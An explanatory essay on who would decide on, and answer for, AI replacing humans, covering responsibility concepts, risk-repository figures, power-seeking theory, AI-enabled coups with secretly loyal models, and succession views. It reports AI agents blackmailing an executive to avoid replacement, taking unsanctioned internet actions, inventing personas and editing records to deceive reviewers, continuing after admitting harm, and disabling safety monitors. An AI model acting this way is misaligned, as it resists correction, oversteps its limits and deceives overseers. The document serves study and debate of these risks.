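# Who would decide to replace humans with machines, and who would be responsible

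## What replacement, decision and responsibility mean here

Machines could take over the work, decisions and power that people have now. The idea is older than the technology. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", is about manufactured workers who revolt. As artificial intelligence (AI) advanced rapidly in the 2020s, computer scientists, economists, philosophers and lawyers also took up the idea. They disagree about how likely such a change is and who would bring it about.

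The question of who would decide has three possible answers. The machines might decide, by pursuing goals that leave people no say. A company, a government or a small group might decide, by using machines to do without everybody else. Or nobody might decide, because the change would result from millions of separate choices made for other reasons. The answer affects who would be responsible, since we would not blame a shopkeeper who buys a cheaper till in the way we would blame a general who seizes a capital. More than one answer could also be true. For example, companies might build a dangerous system in a race that none of them wanted, and the system might then act against all of them.

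### Replacement

Replacement here means that machines take over people's roles in work, decisions and power, whether or not people survive. In ordinary argument, the word covers four losses that can happen separately.

A translation agency that dismisses its translators and keeps the software has taken away their jobs, but they can still vote and may find other work. A bank takes away decisions when its software approves and refuses loans and the staff no longer read the files, even if they all keep their jobs. Loss of power goes further. A government with an automated army and economy would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire or workers who might strike, so its citizens could be alive and well fed but have no means of making it change course. Extinction would occur if an AI system pursuing some goal killed everyone by using up or destroying what people need to live.

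*What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public guide to a large database of published AI risks, has separate entries for automation that removes or worsens jobs, people delegating key decisions to AI systems, and power concentrating among the owners of the strongest systems. Extinction has no entry of its own among the guide's 24 subdomains, but it could result from several of them, such as AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

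Several other terms describe how replacement happens. Handover is the gradual transfer of decisions from people to AI systems, as in the bank. Disempowerment is the state in which people can no longer influence the outcomes that shape their lives, and writers who expect it to happen in small steps call it gradual disempowerment. A takeover is a seizure of power, by AI systems or by people who use them, against the will of those who lose it. Drift is replacement that results from many separate choices, none of which aimed at it. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Chin also describes the entity behind each risk separately from intent, because knowing who caused an outcome does not establish whether anyone intended it.

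### Deciding, and what can decide

Suppose software replaces a bank's 200 loan officers. If the directors bought the software because they wanted a bank without loan officers, they chose the outcome. If they bought it to cut costs, knowing that the officers would have to go, they chose an act whose outcome they foresaw. If the branch managers switched the software on one by one, and the directors watched the monthly figures and could have stopped it but did nothing, the directors failed to prevent the outcome.

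All of these count as deciding, but each in a weaker sense than the one before. Much of the argument over whether "anybody decided" comes from mixing these senses, because many people can foresee a change that nobody chose. People can only fail to prevent something if they had the power to prevent it, so a customer who reads about the job losses in a newspaper hasn't decided anything.

A decision also needs an agent to make it. On a minimal account, an agent has representations of the world, has goals, and can act on both. A cat meets all of these conditions, and arguably so does a company, while a flood meets none. A thermostat, which has a temperature reading, a set point and a switch, is a borderline case. Any agent in this sense can make choices, but some agents, such as cats, don't deserve blame for them.

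Developers use the word "agent" more narrowly. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, and chooses its own steps. An AI agent told to organise a conference runs searches, sends emails and makes bookings that nobody listed in advance. The system's autonomy is the degree to which it chooses its actions without a person setting or approving them, so the same model can have much more autonomy in one product than in another.

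To train such a system, engineers run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs score better on examples or tasks. The engineers choose the examples and the scoring, but they do not write rules for the system's behaviour, and what it learns can differ from what they intended.

Alignment is the match between the goals a system pursues and the goals its developers or users intend. The term also refers to research that tries to achieve this match. A misaligned system may be highly capable, but it pursues the wrong goal, such as getting a high score on a test of its work instead of doing the work.

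### Responsibility

Suppose a lorry's brakes fail on a hill. The driver presses the pedal in good time, but the lorry injures a cyclist. Three weeks earlier, the haulage firm's manager had cancelled an inspection, although a mechanic had told her the brake pads were nearly worn out.

Causal responsibility means having made a difference to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame. The pads have it, and so do the manager, the driver who took that road, and the cyclist who set off at eight rather than nine. Objects can have it as well as people, so it does little to settle who is to blame.

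A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. Most accounts require that the person had some control over what happened and some knowledge of what might follow. The driver did not know about the pads and could not stop the lorry, so blaming him would be a mistake. The manager could not have stopped it either, because she was in her office when it crashed. Her blame rests on the cancelled inspection, which she did control. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for basing responsibility for a later, uncontrolled outcome on an earlier, controlled choice.

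Answerability means owing others an explanation and justification of what was done. The driver owes one, even though his account will clear him. The firm would owe the cyclist one even if an inquiry found nobody to blame. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or be punished for it, and it can fall on those who did nothing wrong. The firm, for example, may have to pay although its directors had never heard of the inspection.

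These four senses apply after the crash. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. The manager had this duty before the crash, and the next morning whoever runs the yard has it for the other lorries, even if they started the job that day.

A sentence such as "people are responsible for what AI does" can therefore be true in one sense and false in another. Developers make a difference to what their systems do, so causal responsibility is easy to establish. Moral responsibility is harder to establish, because an AI agent may not fail as predictably as worn brake pads do. Some philosophers hold that autonomous systems create a responsibility gap, where somebody ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions. Responsibility is also harder to assign when a thousand engineers, executives and customers are involved instead of one manager. The difficulty of holding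 any one person responsible for what many brought about together is called the problem of many hands.

### A divided field

Published frameworks of AI risk differ on whether people or machines are the cause. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and coded 1,480 of them by cause. A risk is coded "AI" if it comes from a decision or action of an AI system, and "human" if it comes from one made by people. "Other" covers risks that arise from the interaction of the two and risks whose source left the cause unclear. AI accounts for 42% of the risks, humans for 38% and other for 21% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The repository also coded intent. In 35% of cases the harm is intentional, meaning that it is an expected result of pursuing some goal, and in another 35% it is an unexpected result. In the remaining cases,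 the sources did not make the intent clear.

The database began in August 2024 with about 770 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). *The AI Risk Repository*, an earlier preprint by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), breaks risks down by cause and intent together, in a revision that covers 1,612 risks up to March 2025. It lists separate figures for risks that arise before a system's release, risks that arise after it, and risks that span both periods or have no clear time. The approximate figures below add up all three. Two of the rows fall short of their totals because the preprint leaves out values below 2%.

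| Cause, as the source presents it | Intentional | Unintentional | Intent unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 11% | 5% | 39% |
| AI | 8% | 21% | 11% | 41% |
| Other | 2% | 4% | 11% | 20% |

The 41% for AI gives only limited support to the view that the machines would decide. Only about a fifth of it is intentional, and "intentional" here means only that the outcome was to be expected from the goal. Most of the rest is closer to malfunction, and a chatbot that produces abusive text also counts as an AI cause. The proportions are reversed for human causes, and people who cause harm in pursuit of a goal are the largest single group in the table. The table has no separate column for failing to prevent a harm.

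Whether a chain of events counts as a "human" or an "AI" risk also depends on where the source begins its account. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, without interpretation. They would therefore code a risk as "AI" if the source described an AI system disempowering people, even though people built the system and switched it on, and as "human" if the source started from careless design.

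The shares also don't measure how likely or severe the risks are, which Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture. The shares reflect what authors chose to write about, and a risk that appears in thirty frameworks is counted thirty times. The team has not yet tested whether outside coders would sort the risks the same way. Most of the entries have little to do with replacement. In the earlier edition, loss of human agency, concentration of power, worse employment and AI systems pursuing their own goals together made up about 17% of the risks, and the split between human and machine causes could be quite different within that group.

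Reported harms tend to have human causes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to apply the same classification scheme to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. The share of incidents with a human cause rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that were intentional and the share that involved fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Reporting is voluntary and the model classified the incidents, so the trend is only indicative. It also covers only past harms, so it would show little about a possible future takeover.

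The same division appears in public debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-interview series whose guests have included many prominent AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break each guest's views on AI into chains of premises leading to a conclusion. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. On existential risk, broadly the danger that AI ends or ruins humanity's future, the guests reached 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones.

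Koçak and colleagues grouped some of these arguments under the question of whether the risk is human misuse or autonomous AI agency. They found 12 optimistic chains and 16 pessimistic ones. Eight of the optimistic chains come from eight different speakers, who argue that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so any danger to civilisation comes from the people who use them. In the other four, speakers argue that the real risk is that AI will amplify familiar social and economic harms. Oddly, the pessimistic chains are also mostly about people. Seven concern rulers or organisations that use concentrated AI power to control whole populations, and three concern malevolent individuals who gain the means to cause a catastrophe.

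So the two sides share much of the worry about human actors, but they disagree about whether misuse is the danger instead of autonomous systems or in addition to them. The argument that machines themselves would decide appears mainly under another question, whether engineers can design an AI system's motives and keep it under control. In the largest pessimistic group there, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, the speakers expect AI systems far more capable than people to pursue goals that have no place for humans. The most common optimistic reply, with six chains from five speakers, is that the drive to dominate came from natural selection and that a designed system would lack it.

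The study is more useful for locating the disagreement than for settling it, because the guests of one podcast are not a sample of expert opinion and the number of chains on a side is no evidence that the side is right. Among the basic disagreements on existential risk, meaning those that would remain if the others were settled, about 40% concern cause and effect, 26% concern forecasts and 11% concern values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun considers the catastrophic risks overstated, while Yampolskiy considers permanent control of a superhuman system impossible. They disagree about whether such systems will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could recover from a failure.

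## How machines could decide on the replacement themselves

Machines would decide on the replacement if AI systems took power to pursue their own goals. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) distinguish this route from one in which people voluntarily hand over decisions in order to cut costs and keep up with competitors. They argue that a takeover would require only that the systems' objectives conflict with people's, for example over energy or computing power, and that the systems would not need to be conscious or hostile.

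The argument that this could happen has five steps:

1. Training produces a system with goals.
2. The goals differ from those its developers intended.
3. Power helps with almost any goal.
4. The system is able to gain power.
5. The system judges that an attempt to gain power will succeed.

The argument depends on all five steps being true. If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three.

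### Goals, and why they might be the wrong ones

For this argument, a system has a goal if it picks steps that lead to a certain outcome and changes them when circumstances change. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers it far from obvious that every highly capable system must have goals in this sense. A large language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next, is not much of an agent on its own. But developers can put it inside a program that carries out its plans and feeds back the results, and they have a commercial reason to do so because such agents can replace paid labour.

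Training might still fail to produce long-term goals that give a machine a reason to seek power. An agent that books a conference and then stops has no use for power next year. An apparent goal could also be a set of habits that breaks down outside the situations covered in training.

If a system has lasting goals, they could be wrong for two reasons. Developers might specify the wrong goal, because they can only measure a stand-in for what they want. Training might also produce a different goal from the one they specified, because good work and work that only looks good can earn the same ratings. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal. If the thesis is true, greater intelligence would not correct the mistake.

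Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that every alignment technique has a real chance of failing under some conditions. Safety researchers therefore increasingly favour combining several techniques, but this helps much less if they all tend to fail under the same conditions. Growiec and Prettner add that people could not correct a mistake after a takeover, so alignment would have to succeed on the first critical attempt. How much this matters depends on whether developers can learn enough from the failures of earlier, weaker systems. Tarsney is unsure how hard alignment will be, and notes other philosophers' argument that agents built on language models are easier to align than agents that learn by trial and reward.

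### Why power helps with almost any goal

A system whose only goal was to make paper clips would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not make any once it was off. Philosophers call survival, money and information convergent instrumental goals because they are useful for so many different purposes. Many writers regard all three as forms of power.

Tarsney states the claim about power formally. An agent faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and always takes the path with the highest expected utility (the average weighted by probability). To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utilities at random. The draw must not favour any outcome in advance or rule out any pattern of utilities, and it must have zero chance of making all outcomes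 equally good.

Power is then the ability to bring about a wide range of probabilities. Let L(A) be the set of all probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from position A. Tarsney compares two positions in four ways:

| A gives more power than B if | Choice of an agent with random goals |
|---|---|
| L(A) contains all of L(B) and more | A is more likely than B |
| L(A) extends beyond L(B) in every direction | A is almost certain |
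| L(A) contains all of L(B) and more, once some outcomes swap labels | A is at least as likely as B |
| L(A) extends beyond L(B) in every direction, once some outcomes swap labels | A is more likely than B |

The result in the top row holds because the agent could do anything from A that it could do from B, so A is never worse, and for some goals it is better. If A also lets the agent shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, the agent can always make a better outcome more likely and a worse one less likely, so A is better whatever the goal. Survival fits this pattern because a surviving agent can act or do nothing, while a destroyed one can no longer influence anything.

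Gallow, another philosopher, had objected that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful trivially true. Tarsney replies that the results also show something about behaviour, since an agent that values a more powerful position will give something up or take some risk to reach it.

Real choices seldom fit these definitions, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with random goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three then have a one in three chance each. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to one in two, and the others then have a one in six chance each. An agent that likes three outcomes and hates one will prefer A, because it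 can avoid the bad outcome completely. An agent that likes only one outcome will prefer B, because it has a better chance of getting it. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position an agent is more likely to choose.

The prediction is stronger for a system that could come close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power serves any goal at least as well as any other position, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. The theorem is therefore more informative about a system far stronger than everyone else than about one with many rivals, for which seeking power would be risky and would mean giving up other things.

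None of this proves that AI systems will seek power. Developers do not pick goals at random, and training might produce systems that avoid power. Tarsney also doubts the arguments that any sufficiently optimised agent must maximise expected utility. The theorem also does not show that one agent's gain in power must be another's loss. Agents compete for power when they want different things and refuse to give way, but if friends ordering a pizza will all accept whatever any of them suggests, each has complete power over the toppings.

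### Ability and the decision to act

A highly intelligent AI system with no network connection and no money could do little. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards as conditions for an existential catastrophe caused by autonomous AI. They deny that every capable AI must seek power. They also warn that evidence for one stage of a catastrophe does not automatically support the rest. If an AI system broke into a company's computers, for example, that would not show that it could control a country.

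Growiec and Prettner expect software to have an advantage here, because it can be copied for free and the copies can run on all available hardware. They think one system might eventually dominate the others. But people own the hardware and its power supply, so software has this advantage only if the owners don't notice the copies or can't switch them off.

The system must also consider an attempt to gain power worthwhile. Suppose it values its present position at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, a position of great power at 0.95, and a failed attempt, after which people shut it down, at 0. An attempt has the higher expected utility if the chance of success times 0.95 is more than 0.6, so the chance must be above about 63%. If the present position is worth 0.9 instead, the chance must be above about 95%. People could therefore discourage an attempt by making success unlikely or by improving the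 system's present position. Tarsney leaves open how likely a system would be to seek power if its chances were poor and failure would leave it much worse off.

An overconfident system might try to replace humans too early and fail, which would warn people. A system with better judgement would wait, and until it acted, its behaviour could look just like an aligned system's.

### Telling a decision from a malfunction

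Suppose an office manager tells an AI agent to cut the building's electricity bill, and one night the canteen freezers shut off. If a faulty sensor sent the wrong signal, this was a malfunction. If the agent switched off everything the manager had not listed as essential, it carried out an order badly. Four tests help establish whether the act was the agent's own decision.

Nobody told the agent to turn off the freezers. If the manager had, the decision would have been hers. American guidance from October 2026 uses a similar test. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, three government agencies defined a "control incident" as a significant action that a highly capable agent takes without direction from an operator or an attacker, and that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight.

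The act serves a stable goal. An agent that reduces power use by different means on different nights is plainly pursuing a goal, whereas a single strange act may be an accident.

The agent adapts to obstacles. If a guard turns the freezers back on and the agent finds another way to cut their power, a faulty sensor is no longer a good explanation for the power loss.

The agent persists after someone corrects it. If the manager says the freezers must stay on and the agent keeps turning them off, her original order no longer explains the agent's behavior.

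No single test is enough, because a jammed switch persists and a chess program adapts to its opponent. An act that passes all four tests is a decision in the minimal sense, but this does not settle whether a machine can deserve blame. An agent can also choose the means to an end that people chose. Machines would decide on replacement only if they chose people's loss of control, either as an end or as a means to something else.

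### What AI agents did in tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails it read showed that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

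Nobody asked the models to use blackmail, and explicit instructions against such conduct reduced it but did not eliminate it. The models' written reasoning often presented blackmail as a way to avoid replacement, which fits the claim that survival helps with almost any goal. The study is weaker evidence of a stable goal or of adaptation, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other options. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail much more often when its output described the situation as real (55%) than when its output described it as a test (6.5%).

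A year later, AI agents targeted real people during a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

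Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. After a public challenge, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

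AISI had not asked for any of this. According to OpenAI, the task prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But AISI had not told the agents how they could use their internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. These problems with the instructions explain only part of the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The agent behind the main effort repeatedly adapted to obstacles and pursued a stable goal, but AISI had set that goal, which was to solve the challenge.

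In a follow-up study in October, AISI tested whether Mythos 5 would persist in its attacks. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far and let it continue. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. In some trials they asked the model whether continuing would be harmful, and it said yes but continued. It justified continuing by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated, and it never wrongly concluded that simulated targets were real. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning".

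Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point to see how other models would behave. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The conditions were similar for all four, so the test setup alone can't explain the attack.

This is fairly good evidence that the attack was not a random fault. The evidence that models persist when corrected is weaker, because telling a model that its target is real is different from ordering it to stop. In July, AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

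The model might also have been honestly mistaken about its targets, and AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real. However, Anthropic found biased reasoning in several other incidents involving its models. In one of them, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the model acknowledged the risk just after deciding to act, then less and less as it continued. A simple factual mistake would not explain that pattern well. Anthropic cautions that the wording of such questions changes the answers, and that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal everything.

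How often agents act like this depends heavily on the setting. AISI (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Yet in another simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra produced 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

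In October 2026, two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened monitoring tools during coding jobs, and OpenAI could not say whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

### The view that AI has no will of its own

Many researchers reject all talk of machines deciding. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru et al., 2021) describes a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. On this view, an agent that "considers" a new identity is only continuing a text in a likely way, and the text may read like a plan because the training data contain many stories about hackers and con artists.

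The goals also come from people. AISI chose the challenge, connected the agents to the internet and turned off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described AISI as having "accidentally attacked other companies" and found the agents' behaviour unsurprising under those conditions. The security expert Schneier (2026) calls such acts "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. In folk tales, a genie may grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted, but the wish still comes from the wisher.

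Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on the access people give it. Organisations have good reason to test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. A system that misunderstood its goals badly enough to attempt a takeover would probably fail those tests long before it had the means to succeed. If they are right, even a system with the wrong goals would not become able to gain power, and the argument that machines could take over fails at that step.

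Critics also object that talk of machine decisions protects companies. In a 2023 statement, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their coauthors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper wrote that accountability lies with the builders of AI systems, not the systems themselves. A company that says its agent "went rogue" draws attention away from the staff who connected it to the internet and the executives who wanted it released early.

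People set the tasks and the conditions, but this does not settle who chose a particular act. If a sales manager sets a demanding target and a salesman meets it by forging signatures, it was the salesman who chose to forge. An AI agent may understand far less than he does, or nothing at all, but a decision in the minimal sense requires only representations, goals and the ability to act on them. Behaviour produced by predicting words could still be directed at a goal.

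In Anthropic's replays, other models usually held back under similar test conditions, which also suggests that the conditions don't explain everything. A defender of the tool view could answer that people trained Mythos 5 to be as it is. That makes them causally responsible, but it doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic chose the attack. Similarly, OpenAI said its agents' actions in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

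The July runs also cast some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that machines will be given access only after they have proved reliable. AISI had accepted the risks of giving earlier models open internet access and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had not thought it needed to tell models with alignment training to avoid deceiving people. But AISI was deliberately testing what the models could do at their most dangerous, so a bank or a hospital might be more careful.

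People can describe an act as the machine's choice without excusing the company or anyone else. AISI's report describes what the agents chose to do and also lists AISI's own mistakes, including the faulty prompts and the lack of live monitoring. Similarly, the sales manager still has to explain the target she set and why nobody checked the signatures.

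## How some people could decide on it

People could also replace humans with machines on purpose, or knowingly risk doing so. A few want machines to succeed humanity. Others might want power for themselves and use machines so that they no longer need anyone else. Most developers of advanced AI want neither outcome, but many continue their work even though they foresee that it could end in catastrophe.

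### People who want machines to inherit the world

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants. They would learn from people, as children do, and then surpass them. On this view, people should not resent such machines any more than parents resent children who outdo them.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that succession is inevitable. In his view, no government or consensus runs the whole world, so nobody can impose a common policy on AI. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, and they won't stop at the human level. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI systems or to people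 enhanced by AI, and he encourages people to welcome this.

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who writes about the future of AI, is more selective about which machines should replace humans. He uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people should want it, rather than humanity, to determine the future. It would need to be conscious, for example. He opposes an uncontrolled AI race because it might produce an unworthy successor.

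Sutton's argument is about what will happen, so it gives no reason to want that outcome or hasten it. Its first step is a claim about politics, and a treaty between the few countries able to build such systems could make that claim false. Its last step assumes that intelligence brings power, but a system's power also depends on the access people give it.

The comparison with children is weak for a different reason, which is that parents usually choose to have children, and the children don't normally force them out. If the machines turned out not to be conscious, they also couldn't enjoy what they inherited. There is no accepted test for consciousness in machines, so Faggella could not currently check whether a successor met his own condition.

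Even a worthy successor might have no right to take over. A family does not lose its house just because a wiser family would make better use of it. Advocates of succession can reply that preferring humans is a prejudice, like preferring one's own race, but people can want to keep control of their lives without claiming to be worth more than anyone else.

The influence of these ideas is hard to establish. Many developers use reinforcement learning, but they can use Sutton's methods without sharing his hopes. A company that weakened its safeguards because it wanted AI to take over would be better evidence. In public, the heads of leading companies give other reasons for their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), cites cures for diseases, economic growth and the need to avoid leaving AI to authoritarian powers. Private motives may differ, and a single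 believer with the right access could leak a model or disable its safeguards. But the public record shows only that some prominent people favor succession, not that any leading company has made it policy.

### Seizing power with obedient machines

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to occupy the parliament, officials to carry out his orders, and workers to keep the power stations running. Any of them can refuse, delay or warn somebody. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check, because a small group could replace its human helpers with systems that obey the group.

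A general planning a coup would need machines that are both capable and obedient. Drones that couldn't navigate to the parliament would be useless to him, and drones that refused illegal orders would obstruct him as much as soldiers who refused them. He wouldn't have to replace everybody. If he needed 300 people and expected a third of them to refuse, machines that could do the work of those hundred might be enough.

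According to the summary of *AI-enabled coups*, the people most likely to attempt a coup using AI are leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they could succeed even in established democracies. The paper is about future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Davidson and his coauthors describe three ways such systems would make a coup easier.

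The leader of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal to him alone. For example, a president might insist that military systems put his orders above those of the courts. He could do this openly by presenting it as an ordinary chain of command.

Secret loyalties would be harder to detect. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to work normally for its customers, including the army, but to serve him when he gave a signal. If that model helped build later models, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

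A few people could also have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. One project might get far ahead of the others, or a few executives might use a new system before the rest of the staff knew what it could do. The people with access could then plan with the help of thousands of expert copies of the system, while their opponents had only human advisers.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview on the same work, discusses how a coup might happen. Plotters could subvert an existing army, or a private group could build its own armed force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle checks and balances gradually, so there might be no single day on which the coup took place.

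Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument depends on a forecast about technology and institutions. Armies may keep people in charge of their weapons, and opponents would have AI systems too. Robots also need factories, fuel and repairs, which the plotters might not control. The argument is more convincing about how people can check a coup by refusing than about how soon anyone could remove that check.

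To guard against coups, Davidson and his coauthors want AI systems to refuse to help with them, and they want auditors to check the systems for secret loyalties. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. It recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single group controls them all.

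A coup might also end with the machines in charge. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with the means of seizing power, and could not easily have other people monitor those systems. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves, even though the plotters had decided only on the coup and not on who would rule after it.

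### Why better alignment could make a coup easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) can lower the danger of a takeover by machines and raise the danger of one by people. They use AGI to mean AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work. If such a system does what its operators want, they may use it to disempower everyone else, which would be harder with a system that disobeyed them.

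Members of the group whose goals developers align the system with can direct it, while the interests of people outside the group have no weight in its choices. A smaller group therefore leaves more people at risk. In principle, the group could include every being whose interests matter morally, but a designer could later retrain the system to follow a smaller group, and some users could find ways around its safeguards.

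Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system statically aligned if it matches the goals people have today, and dynamically aligned if it keeps following their goals as those goals change. A dictator would find dynamic alignment more useful, because a plan with many stages needs a system that accepts new orders. But a statically aligned system may become misaligned when people change their minds.

They examine several techniques and social measures, and come to roughly these conclusions:

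| Measure | Danger of takeover by AI | Danger of misuse by people |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | Lower, if it works | Higher, because the system becomes more useful to whoever directs it |
| Letting people correct the system's goals | Lower | Higher, because they can also give it harmful goals |
| Keeping behaviour stable under hostile inputs | Possibly higher, if the goals were wrong to begin with | Lower |
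| Slowing competitive races | Lower | Lower |
| Publishing a model so that anyone can run and modify it | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The trade-off is not logically necessary, since a very capable system with a firm goal of resisting misuse might refuse to help a dictator. But such a system might also resist when people with good reasons tried to correct it, and customers have little use for an assistant that often refuses requests. A partly aligned system could also be obedient enough for a plotter to use but still unsafe, which would combine the two dangers.

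Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined only a few current techniques, and they call their conclusion about them speculative. The case for social measures depends less on technical guesses. Independent risk assessments, for instance, give companies a reason to look for both dangers, and there is no obvious mechanism by which reducing one would make the other worse.

### Going ahead in spite of the danger

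A developer may want neither successors nor a coup and still risk everybody's future. The developer decides to take that risk only if it knows about the risk and could do something else. The events of 2026 provide evidence of both.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the automation of AI research. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Anthropic and OpenAI then told CNN they supported pacing.

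The letter's signatories did not necessarily all expect a catastrophe. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Mowshowitz pointed out that the signatories had asked for the ability to slow down later rather than for an immediate slowdown.

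In September, Amodei went further and wrote that AI was beginning to speed up its own development, and that the July attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He called building AI too fast "reckless" and said companies must slow down.

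This is strong evidence that the head of a leading company knew a catastrophe was possible, but not that he expected one. Anthropic had raised its own estimate of the risk that its models would get out of control only from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

OpenAI's conduct shows that companies could pause training, at least briefly. It paused some training for about two weeks in the summer. In September it paused again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

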